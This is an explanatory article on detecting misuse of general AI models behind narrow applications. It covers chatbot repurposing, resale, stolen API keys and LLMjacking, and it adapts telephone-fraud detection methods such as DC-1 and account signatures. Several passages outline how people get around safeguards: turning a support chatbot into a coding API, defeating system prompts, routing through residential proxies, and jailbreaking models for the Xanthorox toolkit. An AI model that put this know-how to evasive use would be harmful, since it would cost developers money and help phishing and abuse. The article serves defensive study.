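# Detecting misuse of general AI models behind narrow applications

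## Narrow applications built on general models

A wrapper application is a program that offers one narrow service, such as answering a shop's customers or suggesting recipes, and passes what its users type to a general artificial intelligence (AI) model run by another company. The company that runs the model and sells access to it is the provider, the person or firm that builds the application is the developer, and the person, or sometimes another program, that uses the application is the end user. The model behind a recipe adviser can usually also write software or draft a phishing email. The provider often sees only the developer's account, so misuse of these wider abilities can go unnoticed in what looks like one ordinary business's traffic. Telephone companies and card issuers have spent decades on a similar problem, detecting a few fraudulent calls or purchases among millions of honest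 ones. Their methods may help, but it is far from clear how well they transfer to AI models.

### The Chipotle chatbot

The best-known case of 2026 concerns Pepper, a chatbot that the American restaurant chain Chipotle launched in 2020 to take orders. In March, a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda, the head of Docket, appeared to show Pepper answering programming questions. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, published in June, a developer named Maksim Soltan worked out how Chipotle's chat window communicated with the software behind it and built an interface that other programs could use. Rob Dezendorf, a "creative technologist" in Brooklyn, connected Pepper to OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and released the result as Chipotlai Max. Programmers could type requests into the tool and have Pepper carry them out at Chipotle's expense.

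How much of this happened is less clear than most retellings suggest. Vercel's May 2026 post *Protecting against token theft* presents Chipotlai Max as a recent example of "inference theft", the unauthorised use of AI computation that someone else pays for. Vercel, a web-hosting company that sells protection against bots, reports no test of the project. Gizmodo counted 824 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the project's GitHub page and dozens of copies. This confirms that the code existed, but not that the chatbot wrote programs.

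Chipotle denied that the March episode happened. CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) quotes its communications manager, Sally Evans, as writing, "The viral post was Photoshopped." She added that Pepper uses no generative AI and cannot code, but did not answer follow-up questions about what Pepper does use. Her denial dates from April and concerns the screenshot, not Chipotlai Max. It is hard to reconcile with two other accounts. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) had already reported in March that Chipotle had stopped off-topic conversations, and Gizmodo reported that the company quickly changed its product after Chipotlai Max appeared. A company has little reason to stop a chatbot from doing something it cannot do, although it would have reason to close an interface to outside programs whatever the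 chatbot can do.

It is not certain that a general model was involved. According to the project's own description, quoted in Downes's *ChipotlAI-Max* (2026), Pepper runs on Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPsoft, and "not Claude, not GPT". Fortune's *How Chipotle uses the cloud to stay on top of mobile app demand* (2025) called Pepper an AI chatbot, but that term also covers older systems. Agents on a newer version, Amelia 7.0, use large language models, according to a release on Business Wire, but none of these accounts establishes which version Chipotle runs. Chipotlai Max strongly suggests that people want to build such tools, but it is weak evidence that this one worked.

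Other cases are better supported. Users got Amazon's customer service bot to write a short program and give a recipe for spaghetti bolognese, and CIO's staff reproduced the behaviour. Vercel also describes an attack on its own documentation chatbot. On 12 April 2026, traffic rose to roughly ten times its normal volume, peaking at 1,300 requests a minute. At that rate, the bill for the model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, would have passed $10,000 a day. That is about half a cent a request, far below the $2 that Vercel gives as a possible price for one prompt to an agent on a top model, so the expense would have come from the number of requests. Vercel's account calls for some caution because the company sells the filter it credits with stopping the attack, but it was at least describing its own servers.

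### One request, there and back

Suppose a customer of a furniture shop types "Where is my sofa?" into the shop's support window. The browser sends the question to the application server, which the developer controls. The server adds the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model, and usually the earlier turns of the conversation. It then sends all of this to the provider through an API (application programming interface), which software uses to submit requests to a model and receive answers.

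The shop's server sends the bundle with an API key, a secret string that ties the request to a paying account. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such credentials determine the permissions and allowance that apply to each request. The provider's system checks them, runs the model, charges the usage to the account and returns the answer, which the shop's server displays to the customer. The key never needs to reach the customer's browser, and it does not identify the customer. In a sample request in OpenAI's developer guide, the program supplies a key, the name of a model and a line of text, but nothing about who wrote the text. Anyone who gets hold of a working key can send requests that the provider will charge to its owner.

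Many applications make several trips. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, break a typical exchange into eight stages. For the sofa, it would run roughly like this:

1. The customer submits the question.
2. The server collects a list of the tools available, among them the shop's order database.
3. It sends the question and the list to the model, which may also draw on stored documents.
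4. The model returns a plan: look up this order.
5. The server carries out the lookup.
6. It assembles a new prompt that contains the result.
7. The model writes the final answer.
8. The server delivers it to the customer.

The middle stages can repeat, so one question may reach the provider as two calls or as ten. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of how many people use the application, or even of how many questions they ask. The later calls may also contain a lot of order data that the customer never typed.

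### Why instructions do not narrow the model

A system prompt is text given to the model, such as an instruction to act as a furniture shop's support assistant and discuss only orders, deliveries and returns. The model generates its answer from this text and the customer's message together.

Providers try to give the developer's part more weight. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, first published in 2024, states that the developer's message should take precedence when it conflicts with the user's, and gives a mathematics tutor as an example. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has the model follow both developers' and users' instructions, except in certain categories that call for a refusal or a safer answer. Under rules like these, a prompt consisting only of "you are a helpful customer service agent" leaves many requests unaddressed. A request for a Python script, for example, does not conflict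 with the prompt, because the prompt does not mention programming.

An explicit ban helps more, but it only influences what the model writes. The model can still write Python, and it is the same model that serves the provider's other customers. Malte Ubl of Vercel warns that anything the model takes in, including the user's own message, can override the system prompt, because there is no standard method for separating untrusted text from instructions. Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, told CIO that a system prompt is "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism". Vercel considers a support bot with a fixed system prompt on the developer's server a less attractive target than an open playground, where callers choose the model and write the whole prompt. But Vercel says attackers still get around fixed prompts cheaply enough to make resale profitable.

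A developer who wanted to remove the other abilities would have to change the model. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, recommends that companies replace the large model with a small one that covers only their own subject, though Leggett also calls this the most expensive option.

### What each party can see

Developers can buy access to a model through an intermediary instead of directly from its provider. Hou and colleagues describe cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, which offer managed access to models from different companies, and multi-model platforms such as OpenRouter, which route requests among several services. Either kind of platform can add another account between the end user and the model's provider.

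The table shows what each party can normally see from its place in the path. Contracts and privacy settings change what a party can see, most of all for cloud platforms.

| | End user | Developer | Cloud platform, if there is one | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Own messages and the answers | All conversations and the system prompt | Text crosses its systems; the right to read it depends on the contract | The full content of each request if the developer buys directly; otherwise depends on the contract |
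| Network address | Own | End user's, or that of an intermediary | Developer's server | Developer's server, or the platform's |
| Payment details | Own | End user's, if the service costs money | Developer's | Developer's, or only the platform's |
| Identity | Own | Whatever the application asks for, such as a login or an order number | Developer's account | Developer's account, sometimes only the platform's |
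| Timing | Own requests | Requests by visitor or session | All requests on the developer's account | All requests under the key, with no split by person |

To the provider, an application's many users look like a single customer. If 5,000 people each ask the furniture shop one question in a day, the shop's server sends all their requests under one key, from the same few network addresses, and the charges go on one bill. If one person's script sends 5,000 requests for program code through the same support window, the key, the addresses and the payer are the same. Unless the developer chooses to attach an identifier for each end user, only the text, the length of the answers and perhaps the timing of the requests differ. The surge at Vercel would have looked to the model provider like one account suddenly becoming ten times busier, which also happens when a product launch succeeds.

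The developer can see more than the provider, but not always enough to detect misuse. The traffic that hit Vercel came through residential proxies, which relay requests through ordinary household addresses, so limiting requests per address was ineffective. An apparent end user may also be a service with its own customers. In the case Vercel describes, those customers log in to an adapter, software that makes the victim's chatbot look like a standard model API, rather than to the chatbot itself. Repackaging free access in this way is known as freeloading, and it adds another layer of people whom neither the developer nor the provider can tell apart.

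A modest amount of such use can matter to the developer's budget without producing a spike. Kale estimates that an ordinary support exchange uses 200 to 300 tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill text, and that a simple coding request uses more than 2,000. If one conversation in twenty costs ten times as much as the rest, they make up about a third of the bill. These are an expert's illustrative figures, and others CIO interviewed were unimpressed. Nader Henein of Gartner pointed out that most large organisations pay a flat rate or run their models internally, and Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asked why anyone would bother when ChatGPT has free accounts. Kale answered that free accounts soon run into limits, while many support bots have none.

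### Prevention, detection and error

*Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002), a review of methods from banking, telephony and computer security, distinguishes fraud prevention from fraud detection. Prevention stops fraud before it happens, through measures such as PINs for bank cards and SIM cards for phones. Detection identifies fraud as fast as possible after it happens. A bank typically does not know when its prevention has failed, so it must run detection continuously.

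Developers try to keep a wrapper application on topic mostly through prevention, using a login page, a system prompt, a filter that rejects unrelated questions, and a cap on answer length. The API key is also a preventive measure, but it only determines who pays for the model, not what it is used for. Each of these measures has drawbacks. CIO notes that filters are hard to build without also blocking legitimate questions, and that a length cap cuts off customers with complicated problems while abusers can split their requests into smaller pieces. Using a second model to review each question adds expense and possibly delay. Bolton and Hand describe the same tradeoff in banking, where security has to be balanced against cost and inconvenience to customers.

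Detection is meant to catch misuse that gets past prevention. It compares what an account does with what one would expect from its own past or from similar accounts. Investigators with reliable examples of both fraud and honest use can train a supervised method on them, though it will find only kinds of fraud that have occurred before. Without such examples, they can use an unsupervised method, which looks for the accounts most unlike the rest. Both methods produce what Bolton and Hand call a suspicion score. They stress that statistics alone can seldom establish fraud, so a high score is a reason to investigate. If the support bot suddenly writes Python, for example, a thief might be using it, or the furniture shop that runs it might have started selling programmable lamps.

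A detector that flags every score above some threshold will make mistakes. A false positive is a legitimate account or request that it flags, and a false negative is a case of misuse that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of all legitimate accounts or requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts or requests that are misuse. The base rate is the share of all accounts or requests that are misuse.

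Lowering the threshold generally catches more misuse but also flags more honest customers. People easily confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a flagged customer is innocent. As Bolton and Hand point out, honest records usually far outnumber fraudulent ones. A detector that wrongly flags only a very small share of honest customers can therefore still produce a list made up mostly of honest customers.

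## Four kinds of hidden misuse

Suppose a provider's detector flags the furniture shop's account. The shop may be the victim of a customer or a thief, or it may be the culprit, and the provider should treat it very differently in each case. It therefore helps to sort hidden misuse by who deceives whom:

- Repurposing: an end user takes an honest application and uses it for something its developer did not intend. The programmers who wanted Chipotle's chatbot to write code belong here.
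- Misstatement: a developer gives the provider or the public a false account of what an application does.
- Resale: an account holder sells other people access to the model, while the provider believes it is serving one customer.
- Key theft: someone obtains an honest developer's API key and sends requests that the provider charges to that developer.

"Deceives" is sometimes too strong a word. A person who types a Python question into a sofa shop's support chat isn't lying. The provider gets a false impression only because the question arrives as part of the shop's traffic.

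### The nearest frauds

Of the four kinds, key theft most closely resembles an older form of fraud. Mobile phones of the 1990s broadcast two identification numbers without encryption, and anyone with fairly cheap equipment could intercept them and program them into another phone. The network then billed that phone's calls to the original customer. *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) classes this practice, called cloning, as superimposition fraud, which is illicit use added to the legitimate use of someone else's account. An API key can likewise be copied and used at its owner's expense. Repurposing also adds illicit use to legitimate use, but it requires no theft.

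In subscription fraud, the fraudster opens the account. Cahill, Lambert and colleagues point out in *Detecting Fraud in the Real World* that every call on such an account is fraudulent, so there is no honest period from which to learn what is normal. Misstatement is similar if the developer conceals the real purpose from the start. The closest parallel to resale is call-selling, which Cahill and colleagues also describe. Fraudsters take out a telephone service, often with no intention of paying, and sell calls cheaply until the company shuts them down.

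Card payments offer another comparison. A payment company is supposed to check a business before approving it for a merchant account, which lets it take cards. LegitScript's *Transaction Laundering* defines transaction laundering as the use of a merchant account to process payments for a different merchant that the payment provider does not know about and has not approved. The law firm Venable (2015) gives the example of a pizza business that passes the checks and then sells illegal products under the category code for pizza. Venable calls this a front company, and it closely resembles a developer who registers a recipe adviser and runs something else. A pass-through company is a real business that lets an illegitimate one use its account, sometimes under duress. That is closer to resale. Launderers can also use a merchant's stolen credentials without the merchant's cooperation, which Thomson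 Reuters' *Ghost laundering* classes as passive laundering.

| Kind of misuse | Who deceives whom | Honest use on the same account | Nearest fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repurposing | End user deceives developer | Yes, usually most of it | Superimposition fraud |
| Misstatement | Developer deceives provider, and perhaps end users | Possibly none | Subscription fraud, or laundering through a front company |
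| Resale | Account holder deceives provider | Sometimes | Call-selling, or laundering through a pass-through company |
| Key theft | Thief deceives provider at the developer's expense | Usually, but not always | Superimposition fraud, especially cloning |

A single incident can involve several of these kinds of deception. For example, a thief may sell a stolen key to a reseller, whose customers then use it for purposes that neither the thief nor the reseller knows about.

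### Fronts and resellers

Xanthorox, an underground toolkit, is a recent case of developers misstating what they had built. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, its sellers marketed it as an autonomous AI platform for generating phishing content, malware and ransomware. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox was presented as an independent model but relied on commercial APIs. The models behind those APIs, including Google's own Gemini, were "jailbroken", meaning that someone had bypassed their restrictions.

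The sellers certainly misled their customers, but it is less clear what they told the providers. They can hardly have registered the application as a ransomware generator, but they may not have needed to register anything. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* links such tools to the theft of API keys. If Xanthorox ran on stolen keys, its operators did not have to invent a purpose, because their requests would have appeared to come from the honest developers who owned the keys. The case is therefore good evidence that people disguise what an application runs on, but weaker evidence that a developer lied to a provider.

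Subscription fraud is an imperfect analogy for misstatement because it often ends in an unpaid bill, which is how the phone company detects it. A developer who hides a phishing service behind a recipe adviser may pay on time every month to keep the account open. Money launderers also want to keep their accounts in good standing, so a front company is a better analogy.

A provider that sells directly to the developer has more evidence than a payment company, because it receives the full text of each request. A payment company mainly sees amounts, cards and times, and must infer from them what was sold. But the payment company at least has a category code to check the merchant against. Applications have no comparable standard code, so a provider may have only a sentence of description or a system prompt to go on. Payment companies haven't solved their version of the problem either. CINA's *Transaction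 Laundering and the Facilitation of Cybercrime Through the Online Payment Ecosystem*, a presentation hosted at George Mason University, warns that skilled laundering can be hard to detect and that launderers change their strategies over time.

Resale is harder to define than call-selling because nearly every wrapper application sells access to a model in some sense. A recipe adviser that charges $5 a month does so, and multi-model platforms do it openly. Resale is misuse when the provider has not agreed to it. The customer agreement quoted in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) forbids customers to "distribute, sublicense, rent, lease, or lend" Microsoft's products unless the agreement or the product's documentation allows it. Finding many unrelated users behind one account is therefore not enough to distinguish a reseller from a popular application.

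A call-seller who never pays the phone company eventually shows up as a bad debt, but a reseller of model access may pay in full or have no bill to pay. Hou and colleagues mention Poison Claude, a service that advertises discounted model use by pooling promotional credits from Amazon's cloud business. A provider that relied on missed payments to find resellers would not notice one like this.

### Stolen keys

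Microsoft's lawsuit gives the most detailed public account of key theft, though the account consists of allegations by the injured company. The case concerns the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud. According to the complaint, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' API keys to generate prohibited content. It investigated and found that thieves had taken keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but it does not know exactly how the thieves obtained all of the keys.

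The complaint alleges that the defendants built software and a relay that let other people make images with the stolen keys. Users made thousands of harmful images, including intimate pictures of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft first sued ten unidentified people, and by February 2025 it had named four, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes* reports that the court had allowed Microsoft to seize a domain connected with the operation.

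Three minor defendants in the complaint, listed only as Does 8 to 10, may be the most interesting for detection. Microsoft alleges that they used the stolen access unlawfully but did not appear to generate anything that violated its terms. Prohibited content first drew Microsoft's attention. If everyone using the stolen keys had behaved like these three, Microsoft would have needed some other sign, such as a change in volume or a complaint about a bill.

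LLMjacking, the hijacking of access to large language models, can leave victims with large bills. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by its threat intelligence group and its security business Mandiant, covers thefts from companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. According to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026), the report found charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals that reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. In one incident described in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), the attackers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours.

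In another incident, a service routed customers' requests through stolen model access and charged them about $60 a month for unlimited use. One victim was left with almost $1 million in model costs. A reseller paying for its access would have needed roughly 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that bill.

Not all of these cases fit the model of superimposition fraud. Sugue reports that several victims had never activated the model services, so the thieves had no honest use to add to. Like accounts opened for subscription fraud, these accounts have no history from which to build a usage profile. But a much simpler rule works here, because any use is suspicious. Google advises treating every unauthorised activation as a critical security incident. Unlike a subscription fraudster, the account holder will also want to be told.

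### Who can disown a request?

Customers helped telephone companies identify fraud, since people generally know which calls they made. When cloning went undetected, Fawcett and Provost write, the charges appeared on the customer's next bill, the customer called to deny them, and the two sides worked out which calls were the thief's. This settled the bill and gave the company the labelled examples that a supervised method needs.

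A developer may not know which requests are legitimate. If the furniture shop's bill doubles, its owner can see that the total looks wrong but cannot pick out the illegitimate requests, because thousands of strangers use the service. Comparing the shop's log with the provider's charges can reveal key theft, because a thief's requests usually go to the provider without passing through the shop's server. If the log shows 5,000 calls and the provider has charged for 505,000, the other 500,000 came from somebody else, provided the shop keeps complete logs and the provider itemises its charges. With repurposing, the two records match because the shop's server did send the requests. Someone would have to read them and decide which ones a furniture customer might plausibly have written.

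In cases of misstatement and resale, the account holder whom the provider asks about strange traffic is responsible for it and does not want to disown it.

Cloned phones could also be detected in ways that don't work as well for a shared chatbot. Since a phone account belonged to one subscriber, two calls at the same moment were probably a sign of fraud, and so was a call from Los Angeles 20 minutes after one from New York. Fawcett and Provost report that both checks were believed to be accurate. For an application that serves hundreds of people at once, simultaneous requests are normal. The location check may still work for key theft, if the key is suddenly used from a network where the developer has no servers. It can't detect repurposing, because every request comes from the usual place.

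### Breach, unpaid use and harm

"Misuse" can mean a breach of terms, consumption that the user has not paid for, or harm to other people. These often occur together, as in Microsoft's case, where the image-makers allegedly used stolen access to violate strangers' privacy. They can also occur separately. A developer who lends an account to a sister company and pays every invoice may have broken a contract without costing or hurting anyone. The three minor defendants allegedly consumed what others paid for, but Microsoft could see no prohibited content from them. A subscriber who uses a marketing application to write phishing emails harms people despite having paid for the service.

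Researchers already separate these kinds of misuse in their definitions. Hou and colleagues' study of freeloading excludes misuse that consists only of generating prohibited content. It also excludes services that rely solely on paid subscriptions or developer APIs, so it doesn't cover a thief who uses a developer's paid key. A provider can learn from such a study about the repackaging of free access, but not how much phishing goes through its models.

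The distinction also affects who will complain. Someone who receives an inflated bill has a strong reason to contact the provider. The target of a phishing email usually has no dealings with the provider and cannot tell which model wrote the message, if any did. A harmless breach of terms has no victim to report it. A detection system that relies mostly on complaints will therefore find mainly unpaid use.

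Contracts also make developers responsible for what their end users do. Microsoft's agreement holds the customer responsible for any use that does not comply with it. A separate code of conduct requires developers to put "strong technical limits" on inputs and outputs, to reduce misuse beyond an application's intended purpose. When a stranger repurposes the shop's chatbot, the shop pays for the extra use and may also be in breach for not having prevented it. The shop therefore has some reason not to be fully open when the provider asks what happened.

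### Hard cases

A pupil who does homework in the furniture shop's chat window is repurposing it under the definition above. The pupil has not paid for the answers, but neither has a customer asking about a sofa. Vercel's figures imply a cost of half a cent per request, so 40 homework questions would cost the shop 20 cents. The shop might not object, and the provider may not be able to recognise the questions as homework. A question about the diagonal of a rectangle could come from a geometry exercise or from someone trying to get a sofa through a door. It seems sensible to keep the definition and reserve action for use that is large-scale, persistent or harmful.

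A start-up that changes its product is harder to classify. Suppose it tells the provider that it is building a recipe adviser, finds few customers, and starts using the same account for a tool that writes restaurant websites. The stated purpose is now false, the requests are full of code, and the average answer is much longer. A thief with the start-up's key could produce the same pattern. A false description should count as misstatement only if the developer knew it was false when giving it, or left it uncorrected after the provider asked. Traffic data can offer evidence of the developer's intent but can't establish it, so the provider has to ask. Microsoft says that its customers typically get a chance to explain or remedy abusive behaviour, except in severe or recurring cases. The start-up could presumably explain the change in one email, though a dishonest developer could send a very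 similar explanation.

The security tool fits the definitions worst. A developer honestly describes an application that looks for weaknesses in computer systems, and a paying customer uses it on a system without the owner's permission. There is no stolen key or hidden reseller. The customer may have deceived the developer about having permission, which would make this repurposing of a sort, but the application is doing exactly what it was built to do. An authorised test and an attack can produce the same requests in the same order. Comparing them with the account's normal behaviour will not separate them, because the difference is whether the target's owner gave permission. This may be the most harmful of the four hard cases, and usage profiles are least useful for detecting it.

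Finally, a general assistant has no narrow purpose to depart from. Poems, tax questions and Python are all normal uses, so the idea of repurposing hardly applies unless the terms rule out a particular use. Methods that depend on a stated purpose are therefore not useful here, but the provider can still look for prohibited content, stolen credentials and undisclosed resale, which are real problems for general assistants. Of the 513 freeloading projects that Hou and colleagues studied, 264 repackaged access to the web version of at least one of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT.

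### The argument for borrowing fraud methods

The case for using telephone and payment fraud methods on model traffic rests on four premises:

1. Legitimate use of an application is regular enough to profile.
2. Misuse departs from that profile visibly.
3. The provider learns soon enough which alarms were right.
4. The provider can compare the costs of different errors.

If all four conditions hold, a provider can learn what is normal for an account, raise an alarm when behaviour changes, correct the detector from experience, and choose a sensible threshold. The first two conditions come almost directly from Fawcett and Provost, who say that superimposition fraud is detectable if legitimate users behave fairly regularly and in ways generally distinguishable from the fraud. They state this as a condition for their method to work, and whether model traffic meets it is an empirical question.

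The first premise is most plausible for narrow applications. People ask a furniture shop about orders, deliveries and returns, and these questions change little from week to week. The premise is less plausible for a company that adopted AI a month ago. According to 凤凰网's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times that a firm that has just installed AI systems may regard a sudden jump in use as completely normal, so intruders can go unnoticed.

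The thefts that Google describes are encouraging for the second premise, since 500,000 calls in a working day should stand out on most accounts. But such large thefts are also the most likely to be discovered. A thief who sent a hundred requests a day through a busy application's account might never appear in a report like Google's, so the known cases probably make misuse look more visible than it is. The security tool shows that some misuse does not depart from the profile at all.

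The third premise is about feedback. A mobile phone company could expect a customer to dispute strange calls soon after the next bill arrived, though Cahill and colleagues note that someone may have to label fraudulent calls by hand. For model traffic, the developer may be unable or unwilling to say which requests were illegitimate, and the people harmed may never learn that a model was involved. A detector can still run without good labels, but nobody will know how many of its alarms are correct.

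Fourth, telephone companies could measure most of their losses in money. Fawcett and Provost list the charges a carrier owed other networks, the expense of crediting customers, and the risk that annoyed customers would leave. They add that the costs of missed fraud and false alarms changed with contracts between carriers and the availability of fraud analysts. A provider can price stolen computation in the same way. It is much harder to say how many honest developers a provider should be willing to interrupt to prevent one set of nonconsensual intimate images.

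## Usage profiles

A usage profile is a statistical summary of how an account normally behaves. Investigators need one because a single call, purchase or request rarely means much by itself. The same request for a Python script is routine for a programming assistant but odd for a recipe adviser.

Some people keep one credit card for petrol and another for the supermarket, and Bolton and Hand point out that an unusual type of purchase on such a card can trigger an alarm. Among model accounts, those of wrapper applications are most like these cards because each is meant for a narrow use.

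### Why single events mislead

Fawcett and Provost first tried to classify phone calls one at a time. This failed for two reasons, one of which was that it ignored the context of each account. Suppose that half of a phone company's customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and that thieves use the New York accounts in Los Angeles and the Los Angeles accounts in New York. Across all the calls, fraud will be equally common in both cities, so location will seem useless, even though on any one account a call from the other city strongly suggests fraud.

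The other reason was that honest customers sometimes make calls that look suspicious. After many attempts, Fawcett and Provost settled on two call classifiers, with 1,054 and 1,861 rules. Each covered only about 60% of calls and classified about 75% of those correctly. Fawcett and Provost therefore judged a whole day of calls on an account at once, so that an occasional odd call mattered less.

Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, makes the same argument about AI models and calls a single transaction "almost information-free in isolation". A prompt that sets off a safety filter could come from a curious researcher, a typing error or someone's first attempt to get around the model's restrictions. Lee's detector examines whole sessions, including the spacing of requests, how refusals accumulate and the time of day.

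The evidence for this detector is weaker than the argument for it. Lee knew of no public dataset of model traffic with misuse labelled, and so generated artificial sessions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.993 against the true labels, but that score partly reflects the assumptions built into the simulation. It scored 0.313 against the late and unreliable labels a real safety team would have, because those labels were less accurate than the detector.

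### How DC-1 worked

Fawcett and Provost named their system DC-1 after their general method, "Detector Constructor". They built it to find cloned phones in records of mobile calls from the New York area, and identified the fraudulent calls from the credits the phone company had given customers.

They began with 879 accounts and more than 500,000 calls. A program searched each account separately for rules that distinguished the thief's calls from the owner's. On one account, for example, it might find that a call placed at night from the Bronx had an 89% chance of being fraudulent. Since the program compared the thief only with that customer, the New York and Los Angeles problem did not arise.

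Most rules found this way are useless on other accounts. A rule about Saturday calls from Freehold lasting under 47 seconds probably describes one thief's habits on one account. DC-1 therefore prioritised rules found on many accounts. From 3,630 rules that applied to at least two accounts, it selected 99 that together covered the accounts in the data.

The Bronx rule may work well for a customer in Hartford, Connecticut, but it would raise constant false alarms about someone who lives in the Bronx. DC-1 dealt with this by turning each rule into monitors, small programs that measure how far an account has moved from its own normal level. It set that level from the account's first 30 days, which Fawcett and Provost had made sure were free of fraud.

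The simpler of the two types of monitor recorded the highest daily number of matching calls in the 30 days and gave a signal whenever a later day exceeded it. The other recorded the average number of minutes per day and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the daily figure varies. If a customer averages 5 minutes a night on calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of 2, a night with 15 minutes scores (15 − 5)/2 = 5, or five standard deviations above average. A night with 3 minutes scores zero, because the monitor ignores below-average use. If the customer's use varied more, with a standard deviation of 10, the 15-minute night would score only 1.

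DC-1 had two monitors for each rule, 198 in total, and a further selection step reduced them to 11. The finished detector multiplied each monitor's output by a weight learned from past cases, added up the results and raised an alarm if the total passed a threshold. Security designers still use the central idea. The system described in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) also measures volumes against each entity's own baseline, where an entity can be a person or a piece of software.

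### What the profiles saved

For the test, Fawcett and Provost used about 3,600 accounts. They set aside the first 30 days of each for profiling, which left about 96,000 account-days, each covering one account's calls on one day. In each of ten runs, they trained the detector on 10,000 account-days and tested it on 5,000 from different accounts. One in five test days was fraudulent. They priced a false alarm at $5 of an analyst's time and missed fraud at 40 cents a minute.

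| Method | Best accuracy | Lowest cost | Accuracy at lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every account-day | 20% | $20,000 | 20% |
| No alarms | 80% | $18,111 | 80% |
| Collision and velocity checks | 82% | $17,578 | 82% |
| High-usage alarm | 88% | $6,938 | 85% |
| Best single DC-1 monitor | 89% | $7,940 | 85% |
| Thirteen hand-built methods combined | 90% | $6,557 | 88% |
| DC-1 | 92% | $5,403 | 91% |
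| DC-1 and hand-built methods | 92% | $5,078 | 91% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a company that never raised an alarm would be right 80% of the time and still lose $18,111. Judged by cost, DC-1 beat the hand-built methods by $1,154, roughly twice the typical variation between runs. DC-1 also took only several hours of computing to make, while the hand-built set took several person-months.

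A much simpler detector, though, achieved 88% of DC-1's cost reduction. This high-usage alarm checked only whether a customer was suddenly calling more than usual. Fawcett and Provost caution that the figure probably overstates the alarm's value. Its false alarms fall on the heaviest users, who are a phone company's best customers, and annoying them may cost more than $5. A model provider would face the same problem with any developer whose application had just become popular.

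The collision check, which flags simultaneous calls, and the velocity check, which flags calls too far apart for one person to have made both, saved only $533 compared with doing nothing. Their alarms were usually right, but on many fraudulent days the owner and the thief never called at incompatible times. Both checks also detect only cloned phones. *Probabilistic Approaches to Fraud Detection* (Hollmén, 1999) reports that subscription fraud had become the more pressing problem by then, and neither check catches it because the fraudster is the only person using the account.

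The 20% share of fraudulent days is the main reason for caution about these results. Cahill and colleagues warn that tests with unrealistically high fraud rates make a system look better than it is. If fraud typically affects 4% to 6% of accounts in a year, they write, it is unrealistic to assume that it affects 20% to 30% in three months. DC-1's figure is a share of days, not accounts, but the objection still applies. If only 1% of days were fraudulent, a company that raised no alarms would be 99% accurate, so 92% accuracy would be worse than having no detector. Fawcett and Provost tested DC-1 at other fraud levels, down to 1%, and found that it needed a new threshold each time to keep costs down.

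### Account signatures

DC-1 also needs 30 days of legitimate use before it can start, so it can't detect a thief who takes over an account in its second week, or any subscription fraud. It also checks an account only after the day is over. In the theft of 500,000 calls that Google described, a check at midnight could have come after the attackers had finished.

Cahill and colleagues designed the account signature to avoid both problems. The signature is a compact usage profile made of estimated probabilities, such as the chance that the account's next call will be long, made at night, or placed to a particular country. The system updates the signature after every call, so it always compares the next call with a current profile.

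To keep the signature compact, Cahill and colleagues record only those dependences between call features that matter for many accounts. They give an example with three features: a call's length in ten bands, whether it falls in peak hours, and whether it is incoming or outgoing. Allowing for every dependence among them takes 31 separate sets of probabilities, but 13 are enough if a call's direction depends on the time of day and not on its length. With this method, they summarised 33 gigabytes of records on about 1.5 million mobile customers in 200 bytes per customer.

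The update rule for most features is short:

A′ = (1 − w)A + wX

A is the old set of probabilities and A′ is the new one. X is 1 for the latest call's category and 0 for every other category. The weight w, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly old calls lose influence. A call made ten calls ago counts about 60% as much as the latest one when w is .05, and about 82% as much when w is .02.

To score a call, the system also needs a misuse profile, which analysts build by pooling known cases of one kind of fraud. The score is log(F/A), where F is the probability of the call under the misuse profile and A is its probability under the account's own profile. A positive score means that the call is more typical of fraud than of this account. According to standard statistical theory, no other score is better at separating fraud from the account's normal calls, as long as both profiles are accurate.

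Hollmén distinguishes between absolute analysis, which uses models of fraudulent and normal behaviour, and differential analysis, which looks for a sudden change in one account. The signature score has elements of both, so it is more selective than a plain change detector. For example, a plain change detector would register a change if a recipe application suddenly received questions in Finnish, but the language would add little to the signature score if Finnish were just as rare in known misuse.

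### A recipe application

Suppose a provider sorts the requests from a recipe application into four topics. The numbers below are invented, and the scores use natural logarithms.

| Topic | Normal share (A) | Share in misuse (F) | Score, ln(F/A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | .90 | .05 | −2.89 |
| Shopping | .07 | .05 | −0.34 |
| Code | .01 | .70 | 4.25 |
| Other | .02 | .20 | 2.30 |

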